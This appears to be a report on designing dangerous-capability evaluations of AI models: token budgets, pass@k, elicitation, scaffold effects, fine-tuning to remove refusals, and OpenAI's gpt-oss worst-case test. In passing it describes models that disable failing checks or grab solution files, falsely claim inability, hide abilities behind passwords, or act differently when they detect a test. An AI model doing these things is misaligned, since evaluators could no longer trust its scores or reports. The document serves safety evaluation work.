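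Average progress can hide the most important result, which is whether a model can complete the whole attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. In April, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps without ever completing it. The difference in completions could be luck, because a model that finishes 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

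### What repeated attempts add

An attacker doesn't need a model that succeeds every time. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. If the trigger score is 50%, the model crosses it when allowed fourteen attempts. A trigger score therefore doesn't determine the verdict unless the number of attempts is also stated.

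The formula needs the success rate for a single task, and using the average across a test can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others. Its average is still 5%, but more attempts help much less:

| Attempts | 5% chance on every task | 10% chance on half, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 14 | 51% | 39% |
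| 50 | 92% | 49.7% |

The second model never reaches a trigger score of 50%. To avoid this error, evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task and then take the average. If a model made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The estimate is the share of those choices that contain at least one success. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 50%. The method works only up to k = n, so five attempts per task can't directly show what fifty would achieve.

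McFadyen and colleagues distinguish a model's reach from its reliability. They count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two attempts, and define reliability as the share of attempts that succeed on such tasks. More attempts can make up for low reliability but can't help with a task the model is unable to do. Requiring two successes guards against flukes, but it may be too strict for a danger test, since one success can be enough for an attacker.

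Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones, and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. Efficiency, the number of output tokens a model needs for tasks within its reach, improved on only four benchmarks. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, so evaluators can't assume that a better model will need a smaller token budget.

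Real attempts may also affect one another. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In a company's network, a failed first attempt could lead the defenders to close the gap that the second would have used, or the AI provider could suspend the attacker's account. Either would make pass@k too high. Pass@k can also be too low if the attacker learns from a failure and improves the next prompt.

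The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. In many cyberattacks this is easy, because the program either gets into the system or doesn't. It is much harder for someone who receives ten different laboratory procedures and lacks the training to judge them. If that person picks one at random and each has a 5% chance of being right, the chance of success remains 5% however many procedures the model writes. The person could try them all, but laboratory time and materials, rather than the price of tokens, would then limit the number of attempts.

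In experiments on Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised the success rate by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, 16 points against 13, perhaps because models can check their own work by running the software. Evaluators should tell a model whether it has succeeded only if the attacker could find out too.

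### One long attempt or several short ones

If the total budget is fixed, making more attempts leaves fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten that each had a tenth of it. The table gives average success rates at each benchmark's largest budget, and the smallest total budget at which ten attempts did better than one.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten become better at |
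|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Splitting the token budget into short attempts helped most on the two benchmarks where the model answers questions without tools. On the other three, starting again was worthwhile only if each attempt had enough tokens to explore a problem and test a solution. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

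The large gains on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam may overstate the benefit to a user, who often couldn't tell which of ten answers was the good one. On HealthBench, part of the gain may also be noise, because an AI judge grades the answers and is too generous about as often as it is too harsh. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. That holds for an average, but taking the best of ten scores tends to select answers that the judge overrated.

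*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how the quality of solutions to open-ended tasks changed as models used more tokens. Quality rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and long attempts eventually did worse than independent attempts with the same total number of tokens. The study identifies the point where improvement slows and uses it to decide when to start a new session.

For the lone user with 200 million tokens, dividing the tokens differently between attempts can reverse the verdict. AISI's results suggest that 20 attempts of 10 million tokens each would all fail on The Last Ones, because no model has finished it with fewer than 30 million. Two attempts of 100 million each would give a model with a 60% success rate per attempt an 84% chance of finishing at least once, and a model with a 10% rate a 19% chance.

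The user might be able to afford more than two attempts. The earlier example used a price of $5 per million tokens, but AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, $1,000 buys 11 attempts, and a model with a 10% success rate per attempt would have a 69% chance of finishing at least once.

### A procedure for choosing the budget

The procedure starts from the attacker's total number of tokens, which is already part of the threat model. The threat model also has to include how many attempts the attacker could make before someone stops them and, if they can't easily recognise a success, how many results they could try out.

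Evaluators then need a starting value for the length of one attempt, and the time a skilled person would take is a useful guide. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve a task, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens = a × (human hours)^b

AISI reports an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0 and says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. If that exponent were b, which describes how tokens grow with human time, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but AISI's examples imply roughly 1,000 times as many. The examples fit better if AISI's exponent describes how human time grows with tokens, which would put b between 1.0 and about 1.4. *Think Fast* (2026), which compared models'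 time horizons with the number of reasoning tokens involved, supports this reading. It found an exponent of 0.85 for human time as a function of tokens, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 15 times as many tokens.

Suppose an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens. A 20-hour task would need 40 million if b is 1.0 and about 130 million if b is 1.4. This range is plausible for The Last Ones, where the first completions needed at least 30 million tokens and some models were still improving at 100 million.

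The power law is too imprecise to set the budget by itself. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, although each would take an expert eight hours or more. In coding, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and token use. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

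A pilot test can correct the starting value. Evaluators run a few attempts at each task, draw the capability curve and calculate g. If the curve is still rising, they double the budget and continue. AISI is developing a similar check to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that a model's reach has stopped growing. Evaluators can stop earlier if they reach the attacker's limit, because the verdict depends on the score at that limit. They should still record the slope, since falling prices will let the attacker afford more tokens.

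To find how the attacker would best divide the total, evaluators can use the same runs to calculate pass@k for several combinations, such as 20 attempts of 10 million tokens or four of 50 million, and choose the one with the highest score. Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when attempts are too short to succeed, falls as they get longer, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong failed attempts. The attempt length with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker who can restart freely, but the model may be able to solve more tasks at a different length.

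Evaluators also need enough attempts to notice rare successes. If a model's true success rate on a task is 5%, they need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At 10%, they need 29. At AISI's price of $85 per run of The Last Ones, 59 attempts would cost about $5,000. AISI reports that attempts at its capture-the-flag tasks cost around $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500. A large developer can afford tests on this scale.

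Evaluators will not be able to afford some budgets. The funded team in the earlier example had $800,000 per task for tokens, while the evaluators could spend $1,000. If a model scores 62% at $1,000 and g is 10, an 800-fold increase would add 29 points and bring the score to 91%. If the slope were only half as steep beyond the tested range, the score would be about 77%. With a trigger score of 80%, the two forecasts would lead to different verdicts. AISI considers it an open question whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones, so evaluators who rely on such a forecast should check it by running at least a few tasks at a much larger budget.

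## Choosing prompts, scaffolds and tools

Extra tokens don't help a model that misreads its instructions or can't run the program it has written. Evaluators also need prompts, a scaffold and tools that let the model use its token budget. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

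Evaluators who stop looking for better prompts, scaffolds and tools too early will underestimate the model, which can change the verdict. Anthropic ran this risk when it used tests that it admitted in 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques. Even evaluators who search thoroughly will overestimate the model if they adjust the prompt on the same tasks whose score they report, and this can also change the verdict.

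### Separating the search from the measurement

The *Best Practice* guide (July 2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation as a series of experiments. It draws on the work of nine countries and the EU, and builds on NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the US standards agency that calls elicitation "performance optimisation". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft of NIST AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026.

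The Network's advice and UK AISI's protocol together suggest this procedure:

1. Write down what the test should measure, and choose a baseline, such as a plain prompt in a public scaffold.
2. Divide the tasks into an exploratory set of two to five tasks, a tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, and an evaluation set with 20–30%. No task may be in more than one set.
3. Try the exploratory tasks by hand and read everything the model writes, looking for misunderstood instructions and broken tools.
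4. Test different prompts, scaffolds and settings on the tuning set. Log each change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that made no difference or lowered the score.
5. Choose one configuration and stop changing it.
6. Run the evaluation set with that configuration and report the score.

Evaluators must not look at the evaluation set before the last step. If they read its transcripts (the full records of what the model read, wrote and did) and then rewrite the prompt, those tasks become tuning tasks, and the evaluators need new ones for the final score. Splitting near-duplicate tasks between the tuning and evaluation sets causes the same problem, so two hacking tasks that rely on the same flaw should go into the same set.

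The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks in each set matters more than the set's share of the total. Dangerous-capability tests often have few tasks. AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would divide into 3 exploratory, 50 tuning and 18 evaluation tasks. If a model's true success rate is 50% and it attempts each task once, the standard error is about 12 percentage points on the 18 evaluation tasks, compared with 6 on all 71. Evaluation scores from 27% to 73% would be consistent with that true rate, and this range is too wide for most verdicts.

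Evaluators can avoid this loop by tuning on tasks outside the test set. In an example protocol for testing AI agents, METR (2024) suggested tuning on its public tasks and using separate ones for the final test. However, a scaffold tuned on one kind of task may work poorly on another.

The Network's guide covers tests that a computer can grade. It leaves tests of agents to other publications, though the Network says many of the same practices apply. Agents need more scaffolding, and METR's minimum is room to reason step by step, a command line whose output the model can see, and a way to manage tasks too long for the model's memory. The Network recommends turning off internet access unless the task needs it. If the attacker in the threat model would be online, evaluators can leave access on and check the transcripts for searches that found a published solution.

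### Why the best tuning score is too high

The Network calls tuning on the reported tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Such tuning inflates the score even if nobody intends to cheat.

Take Model A from the earlier example, with a true success rate of 42% and a trigger score of 50%. On 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 5 points. Suppose an engineer tries m prompts that are all equally good, and reports the highest score. If the scores vary independently, the expected result is roughly

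42% + c(m) × 5 points

where c(m) is the average maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.5 for 10 prompts, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. With 20 prompts, the reported score would average about 51%, and the model would cross the threshold although no prompt improved it. On new tasks, the winning prompt would fall back to 42% on average. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because all the prompts face the same easy and hard tasks and their scores tend to move together.

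Tuning can also put answers into the prompt. Suppose a model fails a task because it never looks for passwords in a backup folder. An engineer who adds "always check backup folders" to the prompt has solved that task for the model, and the advice may not help with other tasks. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) treats a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final test tasks as a warning sign, especially if the model fails for different reasons in the two sets. It recommends also testing a less tuned agent, in case tuning has lowered the final score.

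### Which failures to fix

The guidelines date from March 2024 and are an early attempt to decide which failures should count against a model. METR sorted them by how easily more elicitation would remove them:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on nearly every task. A bug may cut off the instructions, for instance, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds.
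- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

Evaluators first remove all spurious failures on the tuning tasks and address the main causes of the rest. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they may stop after the five most important causes. During the final test, they continue to correct spurious failures but leave real ones uncorrected. They can handle tradeoffs either by making corrections during the final test or by fixing the problem in tuning and accepting whatever failures remain.

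METR allowed evaluators to correct a spurious failure by fixing the problem and running the task again, by patching it and continuing from that point, or by counting the attempt as a success. The choice can decide the verdict. In an invented example with a trigger score of 50%, a model makes 100 attempts, of which 42 succeed, 12 end in refusals, 6 end in software crashes and 40 are real failures.

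| Treatment of the 18 spurious failures | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 42% | Does not cross |
| Leave them out | 51% | Crosses |
| Count them as successes | 60% | Crosses |
| Fix the cause and run them again | 42% to 60% | Depends on the new runs |

Leaving the attempts out assumes that those tasks were no harder than the others. This is doubtful for refusals, because a model may refuse the most dangerous tasks, which could also be the hardest. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that the model would have solved every task. Running them again is the only option that tests whether the model can solve the tasks, although it takes more resources.

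METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. In notes on the same resources, it warned that evaluators would underestimate a model if they mistook a fixable failure for a real one, and overestimate it if they made the opposite mistake. It also recognized that a developer could abuse the freedom to exclude or repeat attempts. If the score falls noticeably after these exclusions or repeats, METR considers that evidence of gaming. Outside reviewers can read the transcripts of the final test to check whether the evaluators gave a valid reason for each failure they left uncorrected.

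Evaluators can check their elicitation method on a model whose abilities they already know. METR suggested using a well-known model (GPT-4 at the time) or a "password-locked" one, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the method fails to bring out the hidden ability without the password, it may also miss abilities in the model under test.

### What transcripts reveal

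A score of zero looks the same whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task or never received the full instructions. The table lists some common causes of misleading scores and what evaluators might see in the transcripts.

| Cause | Possible signs in the transcript | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A warning in place of an answer, a false claim of inability, or a plan that leaves the hard part to someone else | Test a version without safeguards |
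| Degraded serving | Garbled text, broken tool commands, or early instructions missing from the model's view | Compare with published scores, try another provider |
| Too little reasoning | A quick, unchecked answer with most of the budget unused | Raise the reasoning setting |
| Too much reasoning for the budget | The attempt ends in the middle of a careful analysis | Raise the budget or lower the setting |
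| Scoring error | A correct answer marked wrong | Repair the scorer and grade again |
| Shortcut | The model finds the solution file or disables a failing check | Close the loophole and run again |

Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" catches open refusals but can misclassify other answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied how test conditions affect models' scores for safe behaviour, using an AI judge to identify refusals. A keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The Network recommends checking any automatic scanner against human labels on a sample of transcripts.

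Degraded serving means that the provider runs the model in a way that weakens it, for example by compressing the weights to save memory, limiting how much text the model can read, or making a software error. Aggregate scores rarely reveal this. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses recorded under Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. In the same study, one service used to access Gemini 3 Pro capped each response at 1,024 tokens. The scoring program could find no answer in 3.0% of the multiple-choice responses from that service, compared with 0.6% from each of two others.

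The Network advises evaluators to compare results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. Two to five tasks can reveal only large faults, because a model that is working properly and has a true success rate of 80% will solve three or fewer of five tasks about a quarter of the time. A full run of a cheap public benchmark is a better check.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Higher effort generally raises scores and costs, though the gain varies by field and can be especially large in advanced mathematics. If transcripts show short reasoning and unused tokens, a larger token budget won't help until evaluators raise the effort setting.

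Transcripts have limits as evidence. A model may behave differently because it has detected signs of a test, and the Network warns that the model may not mention those signs.

### How much the scaffold changes the score

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first, ReAct, is a common scaffold in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second gave copies of the same model the roles of planner, actor and rater, with the rater reviewing the work. The third had the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out. The test used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Each of five models was meant to attempt every question three times with each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts were completed.

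The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts that failed because of a provider error.

| Model | Level 1 gap (points) | Level 2 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Opus scored 56% at Level 2 with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models this was true at Level 1, but at Level 2 the strongest model had the largest gap between scaffolds. Dangerous-capability tests consist largely of hard tasks, where evaluators can't assume that a capable model will make up for a poor scaffold.

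The difference between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so gaps of 3 to 6 points could be mostly noise. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, Opus's odds of success were 3.3 and 3.6 times as high with the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, as with ReAct. The tools may therefore explain much of Opus's 28-point gap. They can't explain why Haiku scored clearly lower at Level 1 with planning followed by execution (23%) than with the planner, actor and rater, because those two scaffolds had the same tools.

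The provider's errors show why evaluators have to investigate failed runs. The errors mostly affected the Claude models on the two more elaborate scaffolds. If the affected attempts count as failures, Opus's Level 2 gap shrinks from 28 points to 14, and a reader might conclude that the scaffold matters half as much.

Starace also turned reasoning off for every model because its cost varied unpredictably. This treated the models alike, but some would probably have scored higher with reasoning on, and the gaps between models could have been different. More tool calls didn't mean better results. At Level 2, models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct and 6 with planning followed by execution, yet ReAct was often the weakest scaffold.

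An even larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The test doesn't measure hazardous abilities, but the gap shows how much memory between steps can add. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness (another word for scaffold) and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

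Reasoning effort affected Astra's score much less than the harness did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at the highest reasoning effort.

TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison. News reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is still far ahead, but 37 points of the apparent difference came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that retaining the reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled Sol's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses,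 so readers have to check which one produced each score.

If a test of hazardous ability showed the same pattern, the same model would score above a trigger of 80% under some settings and below it under others. An attacker who could use the higher-scoring settings would get the higher performance, so the verdict should be based on the higher score. The lower score would still be useful for comparing models under the same rules.

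### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended can also change the verdict. In one part of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both formats. Most of the questions measured safe behaviour, such as avoiding social bias or resisting agreement with a user's opinion, rather than hazardous ability. Fifty came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and are closer to the knowledge questions in a dangerous-capability test.

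| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Models appeared safer when they wrote their own answers than when they answered multiple-choice questions, but they also showed less knowledge. If the trigger score on the MMLU questions were 80%, their average would reach it in the multiple-choice format but not in the open-ended one. Guessing could explain much of this difference. A model that scores 76% on open-ended questions would score 82% on multiple-choice ones if it picked at random among four options whenever it didn't know the answer.

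Part of the difference also comes from how the answers were scored. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. Some open-ended questions still referred to options that the model couldn't see. When Gringras removed three MMLU questions with this fault, the advantage of multiple choice when models answered without a scaffold fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

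Open-ended questions resemble the threat more closely than multiple-choice questions do, because someone who wants to build a weapon isn't given four options that include the right answer. Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade and can serve as a first screen. Evaluators who switch between the formats need to set a new trigger score.

A scaffold can change a question's format without anyone noticing. The main part of Gringras's study tested six models on four sets of safety questions, with and without scaffolds. One scaffold, called map-reduce, divides a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. Gringras traced what each copy received and found that the answer options were almost always missing. In a smaller test, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four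 models, but none of it for a fifth.

ReAct lowered the average by only 0.8 points, a much smaller effect than some of those on GAIA. The two studies are consistent because the safety questions rarely needed tools, and models used a tool in about a quarter of the ReAct runs. A capable scaffold helps more when the model must search, run programs and recover from errors, as it must in most cyber tests.

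### The same prompt or the same effort

When evaluators compare models, they can give each one the same prompt and scaffold or look for the best configuration for each. The Network separates this choice from scoring, which should always follow the same rules. The right choice of prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the comparison. A prompt must stay the same if the aim is to find out how models respond to it, but a prompt that suits only one model is a poor test of what the others can do.

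Starace's Level 2 results for Opus and Gemini show how much the choice can matter.

| Configuration | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Both use ReAct | 56% | 69% |
| Both use planner, actor and rater | 84% | 75% |
| Each uses its best scaffold | 84% | 86% |

Which model scores higher depends on the scaffold they share, and their scores are nearly equal when each uses its best one. The Opus figures again exclude attempts that failed because of the provider's error. If those attempts count as failures, Opus scores about 69% with the planner, actor and rater, and Gemini scores higher in every row.

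Rankings may often be more stable than this example suggests. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Changing the scaffold made the models' exact scores harder to predict, but their order stayed stable. Like a small token budget, a shared scaffold may therefore be good enough to rank models but not to decide whether any of them crosses a threshold.

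For a threshold decision, evaluators should test each model in the best configuration that the attacker could find or build, but how close they come to it depends on how long they search. Starace reports that researchers working on METR's time-horizon research spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. Some of the differences between the models' results may therefore come from unequal tuning.

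Evaluators could address this problem by giving every model the same effort, such as 30 rounds of changes on the tuning set or 40 hours of an engineer's time. The score then measures what a model can do after a fixed amount of work, which resembles what an attacker with limited time could achieve with it. However, the score can underestimate a model that needs an unusual prompt.

Equal effort during the test also doesn't remove advantages from earlier work. A developer's engineers may have spent months learning how to prompt their own model, and a public scaffold may suit the model its authors used most. Gringras acknowledges a similar problem in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, where Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested.

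Evaluators can reduce this advantage by starting every model with the same set of prompts and scaffolds, including the best ones from earlier tests. They can then tune each model for the same number of rounds, and keep tuning any model whose score is still rising. If they report the score on the shared scaffold alongside the tuned score, readers can see how much the tuning added.

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests that another team try to prove them wrong. Suppose the first team reports a score of 44%, below the trigger of 50%, and a second team works for a week and gets the same model to score 56% on new tasks. If the new tasks are as hard as the old ones and the difference is too large to be chance, the first team didn't search well enough for improvements and its verdict is no longer valid.

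## Deciding how much fine-tuning to allow

Even a team that spends weeks on prompts and scaffolds can miss an ability that a little training would bring out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it received. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well, even if nobody has found that prompt. A prompt that supplies the skill, such as a French dictionary for a translation task, doesn't count. Fine-tuning can replace the search for the right prompt, because training on a few good answers may be enough to show the model what to do.

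Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that no reasonable prompt would. An attacker who has the model's weights can use these abilities, but one with only a chat window can't, so the right amount of fine-tuning in a test depends on the attacker's access.

How much fine-tuning to allow also depends on what the fine-tuning does. It can remove refusals, bring out skill that the model has but doesn't use, or teach the model something new. The first two help evaluators measure the model as it is. Teaching shows what someone could turn the model into, which matters for the verdict only if the attacker could do the teaching.

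| Attacker's access | Refusals | Existing skill | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Remove, since a clever prompt may get around them | Small dose, to stand in for prompts the evaluators didn't find | None |
| Interface with a fine-tuning service | Remove | As much as the service allows | As much as the service allows |
| Public or stolen weights | Remove | As much as helps | As much as the attacker's data and computing budget allow |

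### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

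They first made a version with only its refusals removed, by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and general abilities stayed intact. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The table compares the biology model with human experts. The baselines come from the paper and from the model card that OpenAI published with the models.

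| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

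The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The model didn't reach the expert level even with extra training aimed at ProtocolQA.

Fine-tuning added little in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on those rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and the browser produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising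 approaches too soon. Other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions, added at most four points.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated what repeated attempts would add. They used a version of the pass@k formula in which attempts can be correlated:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is below 1, each further attempt helps less than an independent one would. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

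### The comparison models and the release decision

OpenAI used its closed model o3 as a reference point because it had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on every internal biology test except the one on practical knowledge, where it scored one point higher. In the model card, which used the release version instead of a near-final one, o3 scored higher on that test too. On four outside tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average.

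The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not these competitors, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Correcting this bias would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little to what open models could already do. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level. Developers therefore also need to check each model against a fixed threshold.

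OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, and the company released the model. That verdict applies to models from 2025. Kimi K3, a successor to one of the competing models, has since completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It counts five of those six as implemented. For instance, OpenAI added training data that resembled ProtocolQA and reported how much refusals had affected the scores. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or its reasoning. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but not how close it came to OpenAI's threshold.

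For METR's review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published text. OpenAI did not ask METR about actors with more resources than its assumed attacker. METR's example of such an actor is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which even a lone user could download.

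Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated gpt-oss. They used fairly little training data and simple scaffolds, and they didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on about twice as much biology data, and the two performed similarly in biology. Halving the data apparently made little difference, though removing nearly all the relevant text could have a larger effect.

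### Deep Ignorance and the size of the dose

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering caused no clear decline in general abilities.

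The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

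They then trained the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The dose in tokens is

tokens = steps × texts per step × tokens per text

where a step is one update of the weights. With 16 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, 305 million tokens take about 9,300 steps, which the paper rounds to 10,000. The models went through the data twice, so the amount of distinct text was about half as large.

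The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, which is more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards usually last. Developers add those safeguards after a model has learned the subject, and they usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, Qi et al. (2025) caution in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

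The study had two controls. The first was an unfiltered model with the same design and amount of training, which showed how well such a model performs if it has learned the subject. The second was fine-tuning the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Unrelated articles can't teach a model about biological threats, so the models with circuit breaking must have retained the knowledge.

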